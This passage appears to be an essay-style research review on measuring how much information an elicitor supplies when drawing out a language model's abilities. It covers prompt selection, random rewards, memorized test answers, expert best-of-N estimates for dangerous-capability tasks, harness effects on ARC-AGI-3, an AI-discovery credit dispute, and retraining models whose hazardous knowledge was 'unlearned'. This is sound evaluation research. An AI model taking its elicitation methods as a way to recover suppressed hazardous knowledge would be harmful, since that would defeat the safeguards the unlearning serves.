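Elicitors usually try several prompts and keep the one that scores best on a set of validation questions. Identifying the best of 1,024 prompts takes 10 bits, so the choice can transfer at most 10 bits from the validation answers into the prompt. A count that includes the full text of the winning prompt already includes the choice. But if the model wrote all 1,024 candidates, and a program can regenerate them from a random seed, the elicitor supplied only the 10 bits.

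Choosing the best of 1,024 prompts by test score supplies only ten bits, but it can still inflate the score. Arora and Zhang bound this inflation by noting that at most 2^k classifiers have descriptions of k bits. The gap between the luckiest classifier's test score and its true accuracy therefore grows at most in proportion to √(k/N), where N is the number of test questions. On 1,000 questions, a standard bound of this kind limits the inflation, with 95% confidence, to about 4 points for a single prompt fixed in advance and about 7 points for the best of 1,024. On 100 questions, the limits are 12 and 22 points.

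Many elicitors rewrite the prompt after seeing each score, so the number of candidates they considered is unknown. A bound based on description length still works, because it depends on the length of the final description and not on the number of candidates. ResNet-152 had a measured error of 4.49% on 50,000 images, and Arora and Zhang conclude from its 426-bit description that the true error is at most 7.39%.

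### Demonstrations with random answers

A demonstration supplies more information than an instruction because it contains both a question and an answer. The questions seemed to matter more than correct answers in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), which found that replacing the correct labels in classification examples with random ones often hurt performance little. When the researchers replaced the question in every demonstration with the test question itself, still with random labels, the models did significantly worse than with most other kinds of demonstration.

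Random labels are a useful control for counting bits. Suppose a prompt has 16 demonstrations with two possible labels, and the model already gives each true label a probability of 0.9. Encoding the true labels takes 0.15 bits each, or 2.4 bits in total. Random labels will be wrong about half the time, and a wrong one takes 3.3 bits, so a set of 16 takes about 28 bits. The random labels take more than ten times as many bits but contain nothing about the task. An elicitor can avoid supplying these bits by generating the labels from a seed. The model's score with them then shows how it performs with no information from the labels, and only the further gain from true labels can count as the labels' contribution.

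Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, explain results like this by distinguishing two uses of demonstrations. In task recognition, a model works out which familiar task it faces and applies what it learned in pre-training. In task learning, it learns a new connection between questions and labels from the demonstrations. In their experiments with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, recognition alone gave respectable performance but did not improve with larger models or more demonstrations. Task learning appeared only as models grew and kept improving with more demonstrations.

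Counting bits explains this difference. If a model knows 1,000 tasks and considers them equally likely, 10 bits are enough to identify the one the elicitor means, and further demonstrations add nothing. But if the elicitor has shuffled the names of twenty categories at random, there are about 2.4 billion billion possible orders, so the model needs 61 bits that pre-training could not have supplied. The rule should count all 61 as supplied by the elicitor.

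Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities also compete during pre-training, and that models learn less well from demonstrations when the competition is stronger. The finding about random labels comes from models that are small by current standards. Since larger models are better at task learning, it probably understates how much current models learn from the labels.

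More recent evidence shows that a demonstration supplying less information can raise a model's score more than one supplying more. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a single problem with a solution the model had written. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 51.0% to 75.4%. Four worked examples chosen by the model's developers raised it only to 59.2%. A smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, rose from 36.0% to 59.0% with the self-written solution and to 49.8% with the four official examples. A program can regenerate the model's own solution from a seed, so only the problem and the choice of that problem should count as information from the elicitor, whereas the official examples count at their full compressed length.

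### A grammar book in the prompt

Task recognition can't help with a language missing from a model's training data. Kalamang, spoken by a small community in Indonesian Papua, has almost no text online, and researchers have tested whether a model can translate it when the prompt includes a linguist's grammar book. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) tests the book's grammatical explanations separately from its example sentences with English translations. Nearly all the improvement came from the example sentences.

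Unlike in the result with random labels, the score here depends on the content of the examples. One sentence in the book, translated as "He gathered the village people", gives the Kalamang words for "person", "villager" and "gather". A model can't guess these words, so they take many bits to encode under its own predictions, perhaps 3 per letter. The explanations are in English, which the model predicts well, so they take far fewer bits per page. The rule should count every unpredictable word the translations rely on as information supplied by the elicitor. The elicitor supplies the explanations too, but if removing them hardly changes the score, their bits need not count, because a shorter prompt works about as well. The model still gets credit for its English and for working out how to use the examples.

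### Rewards and the answer key

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model writes several attempts at each problem, a checker compares the final answers with an answer key, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The model wrote all the text it trains on, so a program with the same random seed could regenerate that text without further information. The elicitor supplies only the rewards. Each right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, and less when one result is more likely than the other. If the model is right 6.3% of the time, a reward carries 0.34 bits on average, and at 99% it carries 0.08.

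Adding up the bits from every reward can greatly overstate the elicitor's help, because the rewards for one problem all follow from the same answer. In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models on a single problem. They asked Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for the speed of a wind that exerts a given pressure on a sail, 1,024 times per training step for up to 2,000 steps. At one bit per attempt, that comes to as many as two million bits. But anyone who knows that the correct answer is 12.8 can work out the reward for every attempt. Before training, the model already gave that answer in 6.3% of its samples, so stating it takes about 4 bits.

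With the best single problem, the model's score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as with a set of 1,209 problems that included it. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with the one problem and to 35.9% with the full set. The answer key for the wind problem was slightly wrong, since the correct answer is closer to 12.7, and the researchers also tried other keys.

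| What the checker accepted | Cost of stating it | MATH500 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (training without rewards) | 0 bits | 65.4% |
| 929725, which the model never gave | about 20 bits | 64.4% |
| 12.8 | about 4 bits | 74.8% |
| 12.7 | about 0.8 bits | 73.4% |

Most of the gain came without any information about the answer. The training also encouraged varied output, which raised the score by more than 27 points even without rewards. The 20-bit key had no effect because no attempt matched it. A key of 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, led to a score of 57.0%, lower than with no rewards. The correct key added about 8 points and supplied less than one bit of information.

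The gain from training without rewards may have come from better formatting. Wang and colleagues found that a reward for giving a final answer in the expected form, right or wrong, raised the score to 65.0%, about as far as training without rewards did. Rewarding the correct answer to the wind problem raised the score 7.4 points higher still, although the model used the expected form about equally often in both cases. Before training, up to about 40% of the model's MATH500 answers ended in repetition. Only about 2% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers did, and training on the wind problem raised its score by just 5 points, from 40.8% to 45.8%.

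In the one-problem experiment, the elicitor also supplies the problem itself, which is about 290 characters long, or roughly 290 bits at one bit per character. If both sides already share the 1,209 problems, pointing to one takes about 10 bits. Wang and colleagues chose the problem by first training on all of them and ranking them by how much the model's accuracy on each had varied. They also reported the best of up to 100 saved versions of the model, judged on the test benchmarks themselves, which adds at most 7 bits from the test answers. The elicitor therefore supplies about 300 bits plus the training script, and nearly all of those 300 bits are the text of the question.

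### Random rewards

Rewards can raise a model's score even when they carry no information about which answers are correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its score on the same test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding only the format raised the score by 13.8 points, and rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Rewarding the model's own most common answer raised it by 27.1 points, although the elicitor had supplied no answers.

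*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. If each reward is an independent coin toss, its mutual information with the correctness of the attempt is zero, and training would proceed identically with any other answer key. A seed can reproduce the coin tosses, so the counting rule should assign them zero information.

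The elicitor still supplies the prompt. Mao and colleagues took a partly trained version of OLMo-2-7B and replaced the questions with random tokens, but kept an instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and end with a number. Accuracy on real questions began at 20.5% and reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never rose above 23%. The instruction has about 100 characters, so it supplied roughly 100 bits of information about which of its abilities the model should practise.

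Picking the best of 32 runs can add as many as 5 bits, and these depend on the right answers. The theorem doesn't cover that step, and the average run improves much less than the best one. Across twelve versions tested from a later phase of OLMo-2's training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three. The version with the largest average gain started at 13.5%, and the gain was that large because four of its eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%.

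Researchers disagree about why random rewards work. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to the training method, GRPO, which limits how far one update can change the probability of an attempt. They argue that this limit favours whatever the model already does often. The Qwen model often reasoned by writing computer code without running it, and the share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, lists a rival explanation, that this bias is too weak to matter and the gains depend on how good the model already is.

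Mao and colleagues found that a model's current skill does not fully explain how much it gains from training. They trained two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pre-training and one from soon afterwards, on identical stored attempts with identical random rewards. When the later version had written the attempts, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. The elicitor supplied the same bits to both, so the rule correctly assigns the difference to the weights. Between the two versions, the developers had trained the model on 5 billion tokens of selected, task-focused text, which the rule counts as part of the model.

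### Training on the model's own labels

Some methods leave out rewards and ask the model to label its own training data. The algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has the model answer every question, then resolves contradictions by keeping the more probable answers. It splits the questions into groups, trains the model on all but one, and has it relabel that one. After several rounds, each label is easier to predict from the others, and the model trains on the final set.

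*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that methods of this kind have matched fine-tuning on true labels. It also relates them to codelength, since the most coherent set of labels is the one with the shortest description under the pre-trained model. Alice could send these labels in the fewest bits, but she doesn't need to send them because Bob can run the same search. The count of what the elicitor supplies should include the questions, which can contain information of their own, and the rules about which answers contradict each other. Where this training matches fine-tuning on true labels, the true labels probably supplied nothing that the model needed.

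### Had the models seen the test?

The gains might instead come from memory. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test, LiveMathBench, Qwen reproduced none of the problems and answered 2.0% correctly. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to layers that switch the network from reasoning to recalling answers.

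*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that its training problems came from sources that Qwen's developers do not list among theirs. This would show that the training problems were new to the model, but Wu and colleagues had found that it memorized the test problems. A better reply is that Mao and colleagues also found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized. When Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen with random arithmetic expressions, only true rewards brought steady improvement, and random rewards made training highly unstable. The two results are compatible, because Mao and colleagues also saw large differences between runs, and gains in only some versions of their model.

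Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that papers in this area often start from baselines below the models' official scores. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt. The random rewards seem to fail that test, since they added 21.4 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B while the single self-written demonstration added 24.4, although the two figures come from separate studies.

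As with memorized chess positions, the rule credits the model with any answers it had memorized before elicitation. That credit is accurate for those 500 problems but misleading about mathematics in general. On the clean tests, even a model that gets every answer right can earn only a little credit, because a short program can evaluate random arithmetic expressions without any model, which makes N small.

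## Hints, selection and harnesses during a task

A model can also get help while it works. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. Someone watching an agent may point out a file it has overlooked, or pick the best of several possible next moves. The harness, the software around the model, controls what the agent remembers and which tools it has. None of this help changes the model's weights, and little of it may appear in the opening prompt, so a count of the bits the elicitor supplies has to include help given during the run.

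### The price of a choice

Suppose a model writes a working program in one attempt out of 1,024, and an expert reads its attempts until she finds one that works. Her choice supplies information even though she writes none of the program. Keeping only the working programs makes each of them 1,024 times as probable, so her selection supplies 10 bits. In general, if a model produces a good output with probability p, picking a good one supplies −log₂ p bits. This amount falls as the model improves, to 1 bit if the model succeeds half the time and 0.07 bits if it succeeds 95% of the time.

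The credit a model deserves also depends on who selects among its attempts. If a program can check the attempts without knowing the answer, as it can with a sudoku, it can repeat the whole search by itself, and the elicitor supplies only the code for the check. An expert who uses her knowledge of the subject to recognize a good move adds knowledge that the model may not have.

The bits an expert supplies at each step add up. If an agent must get three steps right, with chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, it succeeds in 1 run out of 64, and an expert who selects a good move at every step supplies 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. She needs to look at about 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 moves, while an unaided success would take about 64 runs. Selection is therefore attractive to testers who want to study things a model almost never does.

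A hint can work like a choice when it points to something the agent could have picked anyway. *DetourBench* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which four models attempted 40 problems in two versions, three times each, for 960 runs. A useful page was available in both versions, but only one version had a sentence naming it. Removing the sentence cut the share of runs that used the page by 63 percentage points and the success rate by 41. If an agent has 32 links to choose from and no reason to prefer any of them, naming the right one supplies 5 bits. If the same sentence would work for all 40 problems, those 5 bits are information about how to use the site, not about any particular answer.

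The information in a hint can be calculated exactly when the possibilities can be listed. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) studies teams of agents that each see part of a table of ratings and have to agree on the best option. A calculator goes through every complete table that fits the information an agent has, treats them all as equally likely, and works out the probability that each option is the best. A message that raises the probability of the right option from 1/8 to 1/2 gives the agent 2 bits. A perfect reasoner would gain this much from the message, but a real model may gain less. The method also requires listing every possible table, and nobody can write an equivalent list for an open-ended task like repairing a large program.

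### Expert best-of-N

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to put a price on expert choices in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They wanted to estimate the chance that an agent would complete a dangerous task even when it never did so in testing. If repeated runs produced no success, they split the task into milestones, measured the success rate at each, and multiplied the rates. One task, for example, required the agent to download wallet software, create a Bitcoin wallet and generate an address. When an agent got stuck at a milestone, they turned to a method called expert best-of-N. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe how it works:

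1. Whenever the agent has to act, the model writes N possible continuations.
2. The tester sorts them by the probability the model gives to each, with the most probable at the top.
3. A human expert reads down the list and takes the first one that seems to make progress.
4. If that is the i-th on the list, the method charges log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, and the agent carries on from there.
5. At the end, a total of B bits becomes an estimated success rate of 2^−B.

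The bits counted for selecting a continuation come from a code that gives each position in the list a probability. Phuong and colleagues gave position i the probability 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the top of the list, 1/6 for the next position and 1/12 for the one after. These add up to 1, because 1/(i(i + 1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1) and all the terms after the first cancel. The number of bits rises slowly for continuations further down the list. The sixteenth position counts as 8.1 bits, whereas a code that halved the probability at each position would count it as 16.

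Suppose an agent needs four steps, and the expert takes the continuations at positions 1, 1, 3 and 2.

| Step | Position chosen | Bits charged | Implied chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.58 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.58 | 1/6 |
| Total | | about 8.2 | 1/288 |

8.2 bits is a reasonable upper bound on the information supplied, because anyone with the model, the random seed and the list 1, 1, 3, 2 could regenerate the whole run, and the list takes 8.2 bits in this code. But it doesn't follow that the model would succeed once in 288 attempts. If 15, 14, 4 and 6 of the 16 continuations at the four steps would have made progress, the agent's chance of making progress at every step without selection is about 1 in 13, and the selection is worth 3.7 bits.

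If the expert cannot find a useful continuation either, the last fallback is a solution written by a person. The tester feeds it to the model and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to each token, including any notes on reasoning, given the instructions and tool outputs. A solution of 400 tokens at half a bit each comes to 200 bits, or an estimated success rate of 2^−200. This counts only one wording of one solution. If the model found 2^150 others equally probable, its real chance would be about 2^−50. The method therefore gives a lower bound on the success rate, but a tester who wants to rule out a danger needs an upper bound. The 200 bits are more useful for the crediting rule, where they can serve as an upper bound on the help the model needs.

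### Estimates against measured success rates

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on ten tasks that a model could sometimes do unaided, so they could compare the estimates with real success rates. The tasks involved using a terminal, running Python code, and solving logic and mathematics problems. GPT-4o did most of them, and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo did some of the easier ones. They ran each task 100 times without help to measure the success rate. For the estimates, an expert guided three runs of each task, with 16 continuations at every step. The table also converts each rate into bits.

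| Task | Measured success | In bits | Expert best-of-N estimate | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 0.1 | 0.4% | 8.0 |
| Analyse food sales | 95% | 0.1 | 5.5% | 4.2 |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 91% | 0.1 | 0.2% | 9.0 |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 79% | 0.3 | 0.4% | 8.0 |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 0.4 | 13.8% | 2.9 |
| Secret Santa deduction | 48% | 1.1 | 1.7% | 5.9 |
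| Debug a program | 40% | 1.3 | 5.0% | 4.3 |
| Fibonacci calculation | 29% | 1.8 | 1.7% | 5.9 |
| Marathon pace to the Moon | 25% | 2.0 | 0.0% | over 10 |
| Modify a script twice | 3% | 5.1 | 0.8% | 7.0 |

Every estimate is too low, and the estimates hardly track the measured rates. The doubling task shows why. It has eight milestones, so an expert who took the top continuation each time would accumulate 8 bits, which implies a success rate of 1 in 256. That matches the table's estimate of 0.4%, but GPT-3.5-turbo almost always completes the task.

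Højmark and colleagues use this 1-bit minimum to argue that no formula can convert bits into success rates. Adding a trivial step to the end of an easy task, such as printing "hello world", raises the total by 1 bit and barely changes the success rate. With enough of these steps, the easy task has the same total as a hard one, so the same number of bits would have to correspond to two different success rates.

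A better code for positions would reduce this problem. If it gave the top of the list a probability of 95%, a trivial step would add only 0.07 bits. The researchers think a different prior (the probabilities assigned to the positions in advance) might help slightly but would not solve the problem, and they seem to be right. The expert may choose the top continuation when all 16 are useful or when it is the only useful one. The selection should count for almost nothing in the first case and several bits in the second, but the code gives both the same number because the position is the same. Sorting by probability also causes a problem, since every extra token makes a continuation less probable. A long, useful script will tend to rank below a short remark, so choosing it adds more bits.

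The result also depends on the expert. One expert may accept the top continuation, which counts as 1 bit, while another reads on and picks the sixth, which counts as 5.4 bits. Over ten such steps, the two estimates would differ by 44 bits for the same model and task.

The experiment had only three guided runs per task, and it excluded guided runs that failed because a failure would count as infinitely many bits. Excluding them can only have raised the estimates, so it can't explain why the estimates are too low. A fairer criticism is that most of the tasks were easy, while Phuong and colleagues designed the method for tasks that an agent never completes. The gap is smallest, about 2 bits, on the hardest task in the table. This would be expected if the minimum bit count matters less when the model really needs help, but one task is weak evidence.

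### Weighting the choices correctly

Højmark and colleagues diagnose the error with importance sampling, a standard way of estimating the probability of rare events. It samples from a source that produces the event more often, then multiplies each result by a weight, its true probability divided by its probability under that source. If a loaded die shows six half the time, each six should count as a third of a six, because 1/6 divided by 1/2 is 1/3. In expert best-of-N, the expert corresponds to the loaded die. If she picks at random among the useful continuations, the correct weight is the share of continuations that are useful. If that share is p, the weight corresponds to −log₂ p bits, the amount counted for a choice. The method instead uses a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), which is at most 1/2 even when every continuation is useful.

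The team also tried a replacement, the expert completion ratio. At each step, the expert counts how many of ten sampled messages make progress, then continues from the best one. The estimate is the share that make progress, multiplied over all the steps. The results were much closer to the measured rates, at 65% against 76% for the Collatz task and 98% against 96% for the doubling task. They were still too low on eight of the ten tasks, and the freon estimate was 24% against a measured 91%. This may be partly because the method treats every message the expert rejects as a dead end, whereas agents often recover from a bad step. Continuing from the best message can raise the estimate, because it gives later steps a better start than usual.

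Splitting a task into milestones can also distort the estimate of an agent's success rate. When Højmark and colleagues judged runs only by the final answer, the milestone estimates were too low, and in seven of ten tasks the measured rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval. An agent may reach the answer by a route that skips a milestone. Starting the agent from a human-written solution to the earlier milestones also gives it information. In the script task, a human-written first half raised the estimate from 0.1% to 4.3%, while the agent's own rate of completing both halves in order was 1%. A tester who starts a run halfway through should count the first half as information supplied to the agent.

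For tasks that don't divide neatly, Højmark and colleagues recommended methods for estimating rare events, such as weighted ensemble sampling. This method runs many copies of a process and gives each a weight. Promising copies split in two, each with half the weight, while unpromising copies merge or stop and pass their weight on. The weights always add up to 1, so the total weight of the copies that reach the target estimates its probability. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, applied this to rare but severe failures. They use signals from inside the network to judge which partial answers look promising, and the original model generates every word. They report that this is more efficient and reliable than plain sampling.

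Weighted sampling suits the crediting rule because it estimates p directly. If a model produces a dangerous answer once in a million attempts, an elicitor who picks out that answer supplies about 20 bits, and no expert has to judge any step. Methods that steer the model have to cover all the ways it might succeed. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that when the steered source rarely produces a route that the original model takes fairly often, the weights for that route become very large and the estimate unstable. An expert who knows only the textbook solution creates this problem, because the runs she never chooses contribute nothing to the estimate and the model looks less capable than it is.

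### One model and two harnesses

A harness can change a score a great deal even when no expert intervenes. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions, and its scoring compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline. In September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had reached the ceiling of the test with 99.9%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both sets come from the same model on the same collection of games. The reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

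| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter version so the model can keep working.

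OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of these features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but the harness dropped the oldest parts of this record once it passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it wrote to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but the foundation's own runs with Astra also suggest that these features help.

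The adapter supplies very little information. Its two on/off settings take 2 bits and are the same for every game. The model wrote the retained reasoning about what it saw, so a program with the same seed could regenerate that text. The observations come from the games and are available in both harnesses. None of this includes information about how any particular game works, so the rule should treat the 37-point gap as unlocking and credit Astra with the higher score. More computing power doesn't explain the gap either, because the adapter runs were cheaper at every effort level.

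Sol is a rough control for this argument. A harness that contained the rules of the games would have helped Sol too, yet Sol scored 38.3% with both features on. The control is rough because Sol's score is for the public games and Astra's are for a separate set. When models receive the same help, the difference between them comes from their weights, as with the two versions of OLMo-2 that received random rewards.

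The count of 2 bits depends on excluding the code behind the settings, just as Vergara-Browne and colleagues exclude Python's libraries. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that any developer can use these features, so excluding them is fair when judging what users can get from Astra. But even ARC Prize cannot inspect the preserved reasoning, so outsiders have to trust that it contains only the model's own work. An uncounted component that held hints about the games would invalidate the count, as an uncounted chess engine would.

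Both of Astra's scores are useful as long as each is compared only with scores from the same harness. Many reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize now plans to publish results from both harnesses. It uses the Standard one to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and it believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The Standard score also reflects a model's skill in deciding what to write down.

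Other harnesses may supply much more information. In one called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and built maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize regards those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The bits for the solvers count as Astra's, since it wrote them, and the bits for a general code sandbox are the same for every game. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. If a harness is 100 kilobytes of code, it has 800,000 bits, compared with 2 for the adapter's settings. How much of the credit should go to those bits depends on what the code does. General tools for exploring games would be task-relevant bits, but they would also help with games that nobody had designed yet. Rules copied from particular games would help only with those games, and the elicitor would have solved part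 of the test.

### Who found the enzyme system?

Bits are much harder to count when the task is a single discovery. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that the company's model Claude had found an unknown system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic named the system ART, and its function is not yet known. It has three parts: a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a neighbouring gene for a protein of unknown function, and a long row of repeated DNA sequences resembling those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing.

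Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that the system was essentially the one in his own unpublished research. He claims his team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he can't demonstrate that Anthropic took his work. He says information from his research may have entered the model's training, but thinks it more likely that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

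Some of what the scientists supplied is public. According to Scripps News, they told Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* adds that the instructions pointed to undescribed partner genes next to the enzyme and did not mention repeats. The hint therefore covered two of ART's three parts, the enzyme and its partner gene, in general terms. A supervisor agent then sent another agent to look at the DNA in front of an unusual group of these enzymes, and that agent noticed the repeats while reading the sequence as plain text.

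A rough calculation suggests how the work was divided. The database had 1.94 billion clusters of similar proteins, and naming one of them takes about 31 bits. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the agents found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme and picked 20 for a closer look. If we crudely treat a gene and a cluster as the same kind of thing, the instruction to look at reverse transcriptases supplied about 13 of the 31 bits, and the agents supplied another 13 by narrowing 200,000 genes to 20. Choosing ART from those 20 accounts for the remaining 4 bits, which should be credited to the scientists only if they made that choice and the agents hadn't already ranked ART first. If Anthropic ran eight such searches and announced the most successful, that selection would supply up to 3 more bits.

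This arithmetic counts only the bits needed to specify the location, not the idea that the repeats form part of a system. But anyone who already knew about ART could have given a decisive hint by passing on its location in 31 bits, about as many as four typed characters. A researcher could also supply most of the solution without writing it into the prompt. Choosing this enzyme family on a hunch that it contained something would alone have cut the search by a factor of thousands.

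Mestre makes a similar complaint in an Anadolu news agency interview, carried in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), saying that Claude received a fairly narrow biological problem and a dataset that experts had computed beforehand. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that people at the top of their field had guided the agents. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London disagreed because, in his view, the model had received a broad direction and had to judge what was interesting. Both may be right, since a direction that looks broad in the prompt can still reflect years of knowing where to look.

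The evidence from Anthropic mostly concerns what happened during the search. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that transcripts show Claude recognizing the repeats directly from the DNA, and that signals inside the model respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that Claude could have spotted the repeats without being told, and it counts against the idea that someone described them in the prompt. It is weaker evidence against Mestre's worry about training, because a model that had learned from his drafts might direct an agent to the right place without the reason appearing in the transcripts.

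If his drafts did enter the training data, the crediting rule gives a result that many people would find wrong. It would credit the model with the finding even if the model had copied it from someone's dissertation, just as it would credit memorized test answers. For deciding who discovered ART, a better baseline is what Arora and Zhang's sleeping referee would know if he had read everything published before the search. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* traces it to a 2021 paper in the Journal of Virology, which also described a non-coding stretch of DNA beside it. That left the repeats, the partner gene, and the idea that both belong with the enzyme to be discovered.

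Because this is a single discovery, nobody can check whether the help was specific to the task by trying the same instructions on a thousand similar questions, as testers can with games. Anthropic could run the same search with a version of the model whose training ended before Mestre began sharing his work. It could also publish the full instructions and the number of other searches it tried. If the older version found the repeats about as often, his drafts would be an unlikely explanation, and the dispute would then be mainly about how much the choice of enzyme, partner genes and database had already revealed.

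## Tests in which the training data say nothing about the test questions

An estimate of how many bits a hint or training set supplies can be badly wrong. A tester can avoid needing one by choosing help that contains nothing about the test questions. Suppose a model fails a quiz on the birth years of 157 obscure people. The tester trains it on the birth years of 628 other people, and it then passes the quiz. The training set may hold thousands of bits, but none concern the 157 people in the quiz, so their birth years must already have been in the weights.

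The argument assumes that the training facts don't help anyone guess the test facts, even someone who knows everything else the model knows. It also assumes that the tester chose the training facts without using the test answers. In the earlier example of two random strings, the elicitor's string alone gives no information about the answer, so this design would credit the weights with the whole success, but the crediting rule gives them none of the credit. Dividing the facts at random rules out such cases, because a random split won't produce training facts that act as a key to the test.

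### Retraining a model that had "unlearned" facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used this design to check unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose dangerous or private knowledge. An unlearned model answers badly, but the knowledge may still be in its weights. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed this fact only if the resulting weights would have been the same, apart from chance, whichever year was true, meaning that the answer and the weights have zero mutual information.

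Nobody can calculate that quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it in three steps:

1. They made the model unlearn two sets of independent facts, T and V.
2. They retrained it on T, which had 628 questions.
3. They tested it on V, which had 157.

Most of their experiments used Llama 3 with eight billion weights. They tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to predict the facts badly while keeping its other knowledge, RMU disturbs the network's internal activity on the forbidden topics, and the third method trains the model on wrong answers. They applied these methods to plain sentences, then retrained and tested with four-option questions. The facts came from pre-training and covered the dates of twentieth-century events, general knowledge, and hazardous biology and cybersecurity. To keep the hazardous facts independent, they kept only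 785 of 3,260 questions.

Retraining on T brought accuracy on V back to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. Both models had the same practice with the question format, so the comparison removes its effect. The ratio slightly overstates the recovery, since guessing gets 25% right. If the original model scored 80%, 88% of that would be 70.4%, which is 83% of the original model's margin over guessing.

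The recovered accuracy can also be converted into bits. If a model gets 70% of the 157 questions right, and the correct option is equally likely to be any of the four, Fano's inequality implies that the model, not the elicitor, contributed at least 0.64 bits per question, or about 100 bits in total.

Deeb and Roger tested the independence assumption with invented names and birth years. They took a model that had never seen any of these and trained it on T. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%. Most of the excess over 25% could be luck, because they tried six learning rates, scored the model after each of six passes through the data, and kept the best result on V.

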